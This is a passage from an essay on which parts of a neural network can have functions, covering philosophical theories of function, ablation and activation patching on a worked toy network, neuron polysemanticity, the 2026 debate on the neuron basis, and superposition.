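# Which parts of a neural network can have functions: neurons, directions, features or circuits

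## What a function claim says and which parts of a network it can be about

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another using a very large set of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good enough, and the finished network often works well without anyone knowing how. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out how networks work. Many of its results are short statements about one part of a network, such as "this neuron detects dogs" or "this attention head copies names".

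A function claim such as "this neuron detects dogs" has three elements. The bearer is the part of the network that the claim is about, here the neuron. The effect is what the bearer does, here detecting dogs. The containing system is the larger system that the bearer belongs to, here perhaps a program that sorts photographs. Speakers usually leave the system out because everybody knows which network they mean, but the claim still depends on it. In a different network, the same neuron might respond to the same pictures without affecting anything later in the network, and then it would be odd to call it a dog detector.

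The verb is ambiguous too. "Detects" can mean that the neuron's activity rises when there is a dog in the picture, or that this rise makes the network more likely to output "dog". A researcher who has only watched the activity rise has evidence only for the first meaning. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that interpretability papers repeatedly describe correlations in causal language, and that words such as "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" refer to different quantities in different papers.

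### The parts of a network

The simplest network worth discussing is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer:

h = σ(Wx), output = Vh

Here x is the list of input numbers and W is a matrix of weights. Each row of W holds the weights of one hidden unit, which multiplies the inputs by those weights and adds up the results. The function σ then acts on each sum separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list h contains the layer's activations, and a second matrix V turns them into output scores.

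A toy version has three inputs (fur, snout, wheels), each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and two hidden units. Unit 1 adds fur and snout and subtracts wheels. Unit 2 copies the fur input. The dog score is three times unit 1 plus unit 2. A dog has fur and a snout, so h = (2, 1) and the score is 7. A rug has only fur, so h = (1, 1) and the score is 4. A car gives h = (0, 0) and a score of 0. W and V are the same for all three pictures, but the network computes h separately for each picture and keeps it only while processing that picture.

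Current language models are transformers, which have more kinds of parts. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP, in sequence or in parallel. The attention block consists of several attention heads, and each head adds a weighted mix of information from other tokens to the residual stream. The MLP works on each token's vector separately, as in the equation above, and adds its result too. So the parts built into the architecture are the MLP neurons, the attention heads, the residual stream and the weights that connect them.

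Researchers have mostly attributed functions to neurons, directions, features or circuits, and a network's architecture does not define all of these directly. A *neuron* is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, usually the output of one nonlinear unit in an MLP, like unit 1 of the toy model.

A *direction* is a vector in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron in the layer. It is generally a weighted combination of many neurons. In the toy, the direction (1, 1)/√2 combines the two units equally, and the dog's activations reach 3/√2, or about 2.1, along it. A neuron is a direction that lies along one axis. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) call such directions basis-aligned in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. They note that researchers can go through neurons one by one using only the network, but need an additional tool, such as a classifier trained on the activations,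 to find useful directions that don't lie along an axis.

A *dictionary feature* is one of a large set of directions that a second network learns from the activations of the first. The second network is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained to reconstruct each activation vector from only a few of these directions. The set can contain many more directions than the layer has neurons, which fits the superposition hypothesis that networks represent more things than they have dimensions.

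A *circuit* is a subgraph of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, gives the example of a group of curve-detecting neurons in the image network InceptionV1. OpenAI researchers reverse-engineered this group and then rebuilt it from scratch in a new network. Even a single layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets, as Mueller and colleagues note, so researchers don't find circuits by trying every possible group.

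The word "feature" causes trouble because it has several meanings. For Joshi and colleagues, a feature is a subspace of a layer's representation, made up of one or more directions, and whether humans can interpret it is a separate empirical question. They acknowledge that other researchers build interpretability into the definition. Rabiza uses the word for human-interpretable properties and relationships in the data, which are not parts of the network. A feature in Joshi and colleagues' sense can have a function, whereas a feature in Rabiza's sense is something that a part detects, so it belongs in the effect slot of a function claim. People who work with SAEs use the word in a third sense, for an element of the dictionary. Researchers say both "this feature detects dogs" and "this neuron detects the dog feature", where "feature" means the detector in the first sentence and the thing detected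 in the second.

### Two theories of function

Philosophers argued about what gives a part its function long before anyone asked this about neural networks. They mostly used biological examples, usually the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Pumping is its function and the sound is a by-product, and a theory of function should explain the difference.

The causal-role theory, from Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975), defines a part's function by how it helps explain something the containing system can do. The circulatory system, for example, can carry food, oxygen and wastes around the body. A physiologist explains this capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities of the parts, organised in a certain way, and the heart's capacity to pump is one of them. Part x has the function of φ-ing in system s, relative to an analysis A of s's ability to ψ, when x can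 φ in s and A adequately explains s's ability to ψ partly by appealing to x's ability to φ. Thumping isn't a function of the heart in the analysis of circulation, because no good explanation of how blood carries oxygen mentions it. But Cummins allows that if some psychological disposition depended on hearing one's own heartbeat, the heart would function as a noise-maker in the analysis of that disposition.

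This account looks too permissive, and Cummins tests it on a deliberately silly case. Presumably every part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, the sounds combine into a characteristic circulatory noise, and the heart accounts for the throb. Yet this seems a poor reason to say that the heart's function is to throb audibly. Cummins replies that an analysis is worth more the simpler the parts' capacities are than the capacity of the whole, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more complex the organisation that connects the two. Explaining a sound as the sum of smaller sounds does badly on all three counts. He concedes that this makes the appropriateness of function talk a matter of degree, and finds no way around it. By the same standard, explaining dog recognition in terms of units that multiply, add and clip would be a good analysis. Saying that the network recognises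 dogs because one of its parts does would explain little until someone had analysed that part as well.

The selected-effect theory starts instead from the fact that the heart is there because it pumps, not because it thumps. Larry Wright built his analysis on this in his 1973 paper *Functions*, where a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Cummins objected that what a heart does cannot have brought that heart into existence, and that Wright's "because" needed explaining as much as "function" did.

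Later versions of the theory fill in the "because" by moving from this heart to earlier ones. On the definition that Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defends, an item has F as its proper function, roughly, when it is a copy or descendant of earlier items that did F, and it exists because they did. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends the view that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Hearts pumped in our ancestors, the pumping helped those animals to reproduce, and so there are hearts now. Ancestral hearts thumped as well, but the thumping did nothing to spread them. Amundson and Lauder, in *Function without purpose*, call this the selected effect account; others call it etiological. (Cummins's 1975 paper also contains the phrase "selected-effects", but for an older group of theories that pick a part's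 function out of its present effects.)

The two theories disagree about broken parts. If a diseased heart cannot pump, then on Cummins's analysis it lacks that function, since x must be able to φ. For Millikan, pumping is still its function, and the heart is failing at it. The theories also disagree about parts with no history. Millikan imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of a person that comes into being by cosmic accident. The double's heart pumps perfectly and has every function that a causal-role analysis could give it, but it has no proper function, because it does not descend from earlier hearts. Millikan accepts this result and compares the double's heart to fool's gold.

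Selected-effect and causal-role claims are less independent than these cases suggest. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, uses the example of the polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. The bears with warm coats were also the bears with heavy coats, so warmth and weight went with the same reproductive success. To claim that selection favoured the coat for its warmth, we have to know that warmth helped ancestral bears survive and weight did not, which is a causal-role claim about those ancestors. Buller's argument seems sound to me as far as it goes. If it is, a selected-effect claim about a part of a network would also rest on causal-role claims about what that part did earlier.

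To have a causal-role function, a part must be able to do something within the system that a good explanation of the system's abilities relies on. It need not be one of the architecture's own units, and its history doesn't matter. A direction spread across two thousand neurons qualifies if the explanation that appeals to it is good. To have a selected-effect function, a part must have a history in which one of its effects explains why it is there now. Versions of the theory differ in how demanding this is. Buller distinguishes a strong theory, which requires that the trait beat rival variants in a shared environment, from a weak one, which requires only that the trait was hereditary and contributed to the ancestors' fitness. *Functions and Populations* (2024) defends a generalised theory that replaces fitness with differential persistence or reproduction within a population. Whether training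 a single network counts as selection under any of these versions needs a separate argument.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test function claims about networks mainly by changing a part and watching the output. In *ablation* they replace the part's activity with zero or with its average over many inputs. In *activation patching* they replace it with the value that the same part took on a different input. Mueller and colleagues treat both as measurements of an indirect effect:

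IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is some measure of the output, such as the dog score, x is the input, and z is the part under test. The value of z is z₁ when the network runs normally, z₂ is the substitute value, and "do" means that the experimenter forces z to take a given value.

The measured effect of a unit depends on which value replaces its own. In the toy network, the dog picture scores 7, with unit 1 at 2. Setting unit 1 to zero lowers the score to 1, an effect of 6. Patching in unit 1's value from the rug picture, which is 1, lowers the score to 4, an effect of 3. Both figures are correct. Zeroing measures everything unit 1 contributes to the dog score, while patching measures only what it adds for a dog beyond what it adds for any furry thing.

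People often conclude too much from a result like this. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If changing some activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold on new kinds of prompts.

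The size of an effect doesn't settle whether a part has a causal-role function either. Cutting the power to a pocket calculator stops it adding, but the power cord is not an adder. A large effect shows that a part matters, but not which effect a function claim should name. A small effect can wrongly suggest that a part has no function. Cummins made this point with kidneys, against theories that tied function to necessity. Removing wastes from the blood is a function of the left kidney, although a person with a healthy right kidney can do without it. For the same reason, a network part with a backup elsewhere would appear to do nothing in an ablation test.

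Ablation also works on directions. The experimenter subtracts from h whatever lies along the direction and leaves the rest. Taking (1, 1)/√2 out of the dog's activations turns (2, 1) into (0.5, −0.5), and the dog score drops from 7 to 1. That is exactly the drop that came from zeroing unit 1. The rug picture does separate the two, since without unit 1 it scores 1 and without the direction it scores 0, but on the dog picture alone the test gives the neuron and the direction equal credit for the same behaviour. (The subtraction also leaves unit 2 at −0.5, a value that a ReLU unit can never produce by itself.)

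A layer in a real network has thousands of neurons, infinitely many directions, and too many groups of components to list. Researchers can also train any number of dictionaries of features on it. When a researcher says that something in the layer detects dogs, which of these can the claim be about, and does the answer depend on the theory of function behind the claim?

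## Single neurons

The idea that single neurons have functions comes from neuroscience. By the early twentieth century most anatomists accepted that nervous tissue consists of separate cells, a view known as the neuron doctrine. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow used the same name for a bolder claim about what those cells do, which his paper *Single Units and Sensation* set out as five "dogmas". One is that we should study the nervous system at the level of individual cells and their interactions, because behaviour depends on how those interactions are organised. Others are that a sensory system represents its input with as few active neurons as it can, and that a perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons. According to Barlow, each of these neurons represents something about as complex as the meaning of a word, and a high firing rate means that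 thing is very probably present.

Barlow thought that a scene activates a selection of cells, much as a description of it uses a selection of words, and that each cell keeps its meaning from one scene to the next. He did not think that the brain has one cell for each whole scene. If he was right, a claim about one cell's function makes sense without mentioning what the other cells are doing at the time.

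Cao (2014), in *Signaling in the Brain*, asks whether neurons should be treated as the brain's functional units. If the brain's function is to process signals that carry information, its functional units are whatever sends and receives those signals. Neurons are the default candidate, with action potentials (the electrical spikes that travel along a neuron) as the signals. But synapses, the junctions between neurons, fit this description better, and the activity of glia, the brain's other cells, might also count as signalling.

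Artificial neurons easily meet the sending half of this condition. A neuron in a transformer's MLP adds a·w to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w is its own fixed vector of output weights. Receiving is less straightforward, because no later part reads a by itself. A later neuron with input weights u reads the whole stream and gets

u · (a w + r) = a (u · w) + u · r

where r is everything that the other parts have written. A researcher can calculate the earlier neuron's share, a(u · w), but the later neuron gets only the total, and it would respond in the same way if some other component had supplied the same amount. Individual weights look more like Cao's synapses, since in a simple MLP each weight joins one sender to one receiver.

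### Why the neuron axes are special

Geometrically, the direction (1, 1)/√2 in the toy network is as good as either hidden unit's own axis. The case for preferring neurons rests on the nonlinearity. Without it, the output would be VWx, and a programmer could replace W with RW and V with VRᵀ for any rotation R of the activation space. The hidden units would all be different, but the output for every picture would stay the same because RᵀR is the identity. The network's behaviour therefore could not show which set of units was the right one.

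With ReLU between W and V this no longer works. ReLU clips each coordinate separately, so moving the axes changes what the network computes. Suppose we keep the toy network's weights but clip along the two diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2 instead of along the units. Before clipping, the dog picture gives (2, 1), which is 3/√2 along the first diagonal and −1/√2 along the second. Clipping removes the negative part and leaves (1.5, 1.5), so the dog score is 6 instead of 7. The car gives (−1, 0) before clipping and (−0.5, 0.5) after it, so its score falls from 0 to −1. The rug's score stays at 4.

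A layer that applies ReLU to each neuron separately has what researchers call a privileged basis. Changing the axes before ReLU gives the same result as changing them after it only if the change swaps whole neurons or multiplies them by positive numbers, neither of which mixes neurons together. The residual stream has no nonlinearity acting on each of its coordinates, so this argument doesn't apply to its axes.

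On the causal-role theory, this supports the view that neurons have functions. Each neuron carries out one operation, and together these operations explain the layer exactly. But a neuron's contribution may not have a short description in terms of dogs or anything else that people have words for, because a network could compute entirely with its neurons while each of them responded to a mix of unrelated inputs.

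### Matching neurons with concepts

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that when Szegedy and colleagues examined image networks in 2013, individual neurons seemed to them no more interpretable than random linear combinations of neurons.

*Network Dissection* (Bau et al., 2017) measured how closely single units match concepts that people recognise, instead of relying on impressions. Bau and colleagues assembled 63,305 images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, such as objects, parts, materials and colours. Each unit in the image networks they studied applies the same weights at every position in an image. For each unit, they marked the positions where its activity was in its top 0.5% and compared the marked region with the labelled regions. They counted the unit as a detector for a concept when the overlap was more than 4% of the two regions' combined area.

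Then they rotated the layer's axes and counted again. The rotated layer held the same information, and a classifier could use it equally well, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell as the rotation increased. In that network, at least, human concepts lined up better with the neurons than with arbitrary directions. The four per cent threshold is low, and the method can't find a concept that isn't on the list. Neither problem obviously favours the original axes, though, so the comparison is better evidence than the count alone.

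Language models were harder, since nobody can label text in the same way for everything a neuron might respond to. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons instead. They showed it passages of text together with one neuron's activations and asked what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then had to predict the neuron's activations on other text from the description alone, and the description's score was roughly the correlation between the predicted and real activations. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and a little over 1,000 got descriptions scoring 0.8 or more. Cammarata (2026), who started the project, says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

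A low score may mean that the neuron has no simple description or that GPT-4 failed to find one, and the method can't show which.

In 2024 Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce trained smaller models to do the same work and published descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (14,336 in each of its 32 layers). Like OpenAI's, these descriptions cover what activates a neuron but not how its activity affects the output.

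### Neurons that respond to several things

The main reason to doubt that neurons are the right parts to assign functions to is that many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, the image network with the curve detectors. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) reported that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They thought it was not responding to something these have in common, because the images they generated to excite it showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle shared pattern.

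Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because so many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. A rater scored the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model out of 14, and the median neuron got 0, which Cammarata says means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a model represents unrelated things using the same neurons.

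If neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and car fronts, as Olah and colleagues described, then it is false to say that it detects cats, and true but odd to say that it detects cats or car fronts. The causal-role theory allows a function to include an "or". But the next layer receives the same number from this neuron for a cat and for a car, so it must use other neurons to tell them apart, and an explanation of how the network recognises cats can't rely on this neuron alone.

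### Selectivity and importance

Even a neuron that responds to exactly one thing may not have the function of detecting it. Morcos and colleagues (2018) studied this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, with a measure of how strongly a unit prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for the other classes. The measure is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes.

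We can give the toy network a third hidden unit that copies the snout input, and set its weight in V to zero. Its activity is 1 for the dog picture and 0 for the rug and the car, so its selectivity is 1. Unit 1, with activities of 2, 1 and 0, has a selectivity of only 0.6. But removing unit 1 lowers the dog score by 6 points, while removing the third unit changes nothing because the output doesn't depend on it.

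Morcos and colleagues ablated units in image classifiers and measured how much performance dropped. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the drop. Units with no clear preference could matter as much as units that looked like cat detectors.

That experiment compared units within an already trained network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the objective that rewarded or penalised it. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without hurting test accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about two percentage points. In another network, trained on a different set of images, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than two points. Increasing selectivity made every network worse. A good classifier therefore does not need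 class-selective neurons.

Selective neurons may still have functions. Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba (2018) repeated the ablations and measured accuracy on each class. Removing one unit still hardly changed overall accuracy, but it could greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes, and a unit's selectivity helped to predict these drops. On Cummins's analysis this is expected, because a unit that contributes to recognising dogs may add almost nothing to the capacity to sort images into a thousand classes. The claim that a unit detects dogs should therefore be tested against the network's capacity to recognise dogs rather than its overall accuracy.

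Redundancy can hide a neuron's contribution. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". The researchers switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers and measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, using KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons working and 4.56 with none. With only one of the six working, a neuron in layer 14, it was 0.68. But when the researchers removed only that neuron and kept the other five, the divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07, so a researcher who ablated it alone would conclude that it does nothing for "an".

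If a neuron responds to X, it is reasonable to guess that it is for X, but further facts can overturn that guess. A causal-role claim fails if nothing later in the network uses the response, or if later parts use it for something other than X. A selected-effect claim also requires that the response helps explain why the neuron came to be as it is. A neuron can respond to X because X usually accompanied something else during training, just as the polar bear's coat became heavy as a by-product of becoming warm.

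### The 2026 defence of the neuron

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the field had misread the evidence for polysemanticity. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to him, most neurons in modern networks do one main job. When a neuron seems to do several unrelated jobs, he argues, the cause is usually poor tools, a poor description, a network that learned badly, or an orderly kind of growth, and hardly ever arbitrary packing.

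Cammarata's best-known example is 4e:55. The blogger thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes him as saying that when he looked again at the grid of cat and car images, he saw a V-shape neuron within seconds. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The V-shape description is better than a story made up to fit two pictures, because it correctly separates cases that "cat or car front" doesn't cover. But it contradicts what Olah and colleagues saw in their generated images, and Cammarata has since softened it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

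Cammarata calls the orderly kind of growth recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins responding to new inputs related to those it already responds to. In his example, a neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters are not adjacent. Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic.

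This explains why the responses share a neuron, but it doesn't show whether the neuron has one function. Even with a common history, "iy" and "do it yourself" could have separate jobs in the finished network. On the causal-role theory, the answer depends on whether later layers do the same thing with the neuron's output in both cases. On the selected-effect theory, history matters directly, but the answer depends on whether training kept each response because of what it did. The fact that one response grew out of an older one doesn't show that.

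Cammarata's strongest evidence against arbitrary packing comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He says the neurons in the small versions covered coarser concepts, so that a small network had one car neuron where a large one had many neurons for specific cars. If lack of space forced networks to mix unrelated things, the small versions should have mixed them the most. The judgement of what is "easily interpretable" is his own, but the comparison does suggest that whether neurons make good bearers of functions depends on the network, so findings about InceptionV1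 shouldn't be generalized to every network.

The figures for language models are less solid. Neurons in many recent models multiply two weighted sums, one of which goes through the nonlinearity first, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Each of these two sides is called a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation still needs explaining and on what counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one job or three.

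The audit's tools also made mistakes. They assigned the *Titanic* neuron "unrelated jobs" because they used only the text before it fired. In many of those cases, it was firing because the next word was going to be "boat". Describing the neuron by what it predicts, rather than by what excites it, gave a sensible function.

Newspapers set the 90% beside the 1.7% from 2023, but thezvi points out that the two figures don't measure the same thing. They come from different models, and the 2023 figure depends on how well a description predicts a neuron's activations, whereas the 90% depends on how many jobs a neuron has. Hindustan Times reports Cammarata's estimate for GPT-2 XL, the model used in 2023, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. That standard is still looser than the 2023 one. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel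 Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thought that it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and two colleagues (2026) answer part of this complaint by counting a neuron's "modes". A mode is a group of firings that share the same connections, meaning that the same earlier parts of the network drive the neuron and the same later parts use its output. The paper treats the similarity of the texts that excite the neuron as secondary, so two firings on very different texts belong to one mode if the neuron plays the same part in the computation both times. This is close to Cummins's way of assigning functions.

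In a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect comes from the few activations in its top 3% or bottom 3%. This sparse activity is also some evidence that the neurons are a privileged basis, meaning the layer's natural axes. If a few neurons in a layer are strongly active and the rest are close to zero, rotating the axes will generally spread the same activity over many coordinates.

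Most neurons then had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal weight than the others. The rest had a few modes, and the researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, the researchers tested whether short descriptions written by AI agents could predict what a neuron does. A judge model given only the description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions, and replacing its strong activations with ones simulated from the description undid 73% of the damage that the researchers considered recoverable. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

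The 73% result is the most persuasive of these for a claim about function, because it tests how the rest of the network behaves when the description determines the neuron's activation. The 95% result is easier to achieve. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, and a description that mentioned only Colorado would still distinguish most of its firings from random text. A description that leaves out something rare can still score well on tests that average over many firings.

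*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reaches a similar view by looking at neurons' outputs. A neuron can only add or subtract some amount of the same vector w in the residual stream, whatever activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks as polysemantic as 4e:55 if judged by its inputs, even though it adds the same name in both contexts. Its Transluce-style description, which lists what activates it, doesn't include John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This test would not detect a neuron that added one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others.

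Neurons have thus regained much of the standing they lost after 2020. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) even reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. But good descriptions of every neuron might still miss what neurons mean in combination. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that a neuron for pointed objects could mean something quite different when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Later layers compute weighted sums over many neurons, so they could respond to a combination whose meaning is unrelated to that of either neuron alone.

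## Linear directions and superposition

A later neuron receives only a weighted sum of earlier neurons' activations. That sum depends only on how far the activations extend along the direction of the neuron's input weights u. A researcher can therefore find out what drives the neuron by studying this direction and treating the earlier neurons as contributors to it.

### Patterns over many units

The idea is much older than current networks. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) described two ways a network can represent things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

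They thought the second scheme was worth the trouble partly because it generalizes. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights that lead out of the units active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network now also predicts that gorillas like onions. With one unit per ape, learning about chimpanzees doesn't change the predictions about gorillas unless the designer adds a mechanism for that.

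Distributed representations make it hard to say what a single unit is for, but larger parts of a network can still have functions. Hinton and colleagues knew of the evidence that different brain regions do different jobs, and thought it was compatible with distributed representations. They pictured separate modules for, say, mental images and sentence structure, with distributed patterns inside each module. The representations are then "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". It is stranger to assign a function to a pattern than to a module, because a pattern that isn't currently active doesn't exist anywhere in the network. Only the weights that can recreate it persist, and each weight helps to store many patterns.

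Paul Smolensky put the same idea geometrically in another 1986 chapter. The activity of n units is a point in an n-dimensional space. We can describe the point by its coordinates along the units or along the patterns that stand for concepts. In a linear network, equations of the same form hold in both descriptions, but nonlinear units break this equivalence, as in the clipping example.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) separates different meanings of "distributed" using sixteen stimuli made from four shapes and four colours. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each stimulus. Eight neurons are enough if four represent shapes and four represent colours. Four are enough if every stimulus gets its own on-off pattern, since 2⁴ = 16, but then the network cannot represent two stimuli at once. If the red triangle is 0001 and the blue square is 0010, the two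 together give 0011, which already represents another stimulus. The eight-neuron code contains a neuron that detects red, whereas each neuron in the four-neuron code has meaning only in combination with the other three.

Neuroscientists have also found neurons that respond to mixtures of things, a property called mixed selectivity. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that were remembering sequences of objects. Even after they had removed single cells' selectivity for one aspect of the task, they could still decode that aspect from the population's activity. This activity also varied along fewer dimensions on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

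A small example shows why mixing could help. Suppose an animal should press a lever when exactly one of two lights is on. Let a and b be +1 for a light that is on and −1 for one that is off, with one neuron carrying a and another carrying b. A readout of the form w₁a + w₂b + c can't solve the task. Its values for "both on" and "both off" add up to 2c, and so do its values for the two cases with one light on, so no threshold separates the first pair from the second. If a third neuron carries the product ab, the readout can use that neuron alone.

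The third neuron fires when both lights are on and also when both are off, so it would seem polysemantic to someone looking for one concept per neuron. Yet it has a clear causal role, because the animal's ability to do the task depends on this mixture. The mixing has to be nonlinear for this to work. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, neurons that merely add up several variables don't bring the same advantage, and they turn up only marginally in recordings. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes are also more reliable, so we should expect them even in tasks that don't need the combinations.

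### Superposition in a network with known features

Superposition, the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons, is possible because directions can overlap slightly, so that more of them fit than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues wanted to see whether training really produces this, so they built a network for which they had chosen the features themselves:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

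The input x lists the strengths of n features. The network squeezes them into a vector h with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original list. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i, and the network uses the same vector to write the feature into h and to read it out again. Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

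L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. Adding the ReLU makes the result depend on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU network with five features and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always active, it represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it kept all five. With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the five directions formed a regular pentagon.

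Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Put the directions at 120° to each other, with no bias (b = 0):

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), W₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of each vector with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −1/2. For features of strength 1, the network then computes:

| Active features | h | Readouts Wᵀh | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
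| 1 only | (1, 0) | (1, −1/2, −1/2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When feature 1 is active alone, it produces an unwanted readout of −1/2 for each of the other two features. ReLU replaces both with zero, so the output is correct. When two features are active, each cancels half of the other, so the network outputs the right features at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel completely and the network outputs zero for all of them.

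Despite these errors, the triangular arrangement has a lower loss than dropping a feature if features are rarely active together. If each feature is independently active one time in ten, exactly two are active on 2.7% of inputs, with a squared error of 1/2, and all three are active on 0.1%, with a squared error of 3. The average loss is 0.027 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 3 = 0.0165. A network that gave two features an axis each and dropped the third would have a squared error of 1 whenever the third was active, so its average loss would be 0.1, about six times as high. But if each feature is active half the time, the triangle's average loss is 0.5625 and the other network's is 0.5, so dropping a feature is better.

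Elhage and colleagues describe training as a balance between the benefit of representing another feature and the interference this causes. When they varied the sparsity and importance of features in their experiments, a feature switched fairly sharply between not being represented, sharing dimensions and having a dimension to itself.

In the example, the first hidden neuron has activity 1, −1/2 and −1/2 for the three features, and the second has 0, 0.87 and −0.87. The second neuron ignores feature 1 only because of how the triangle is oriented. Turning the triangle by 15° changes the first neuron's activities to 0.97, −0.71 and −0.26 and the second's to 0.26, 0.71 and −0.97, so both neurons respond to all three features. The output stays the same, because WᵀW depends only on the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them. No rotation can give every feature its own neuron, since there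 are three features and two neurons.

In this network, "detects feature 1" is true of the direction W₁ and of neither neuron. It would be too simple to say that each direction has a dimension's worth of network to itself, though. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature as

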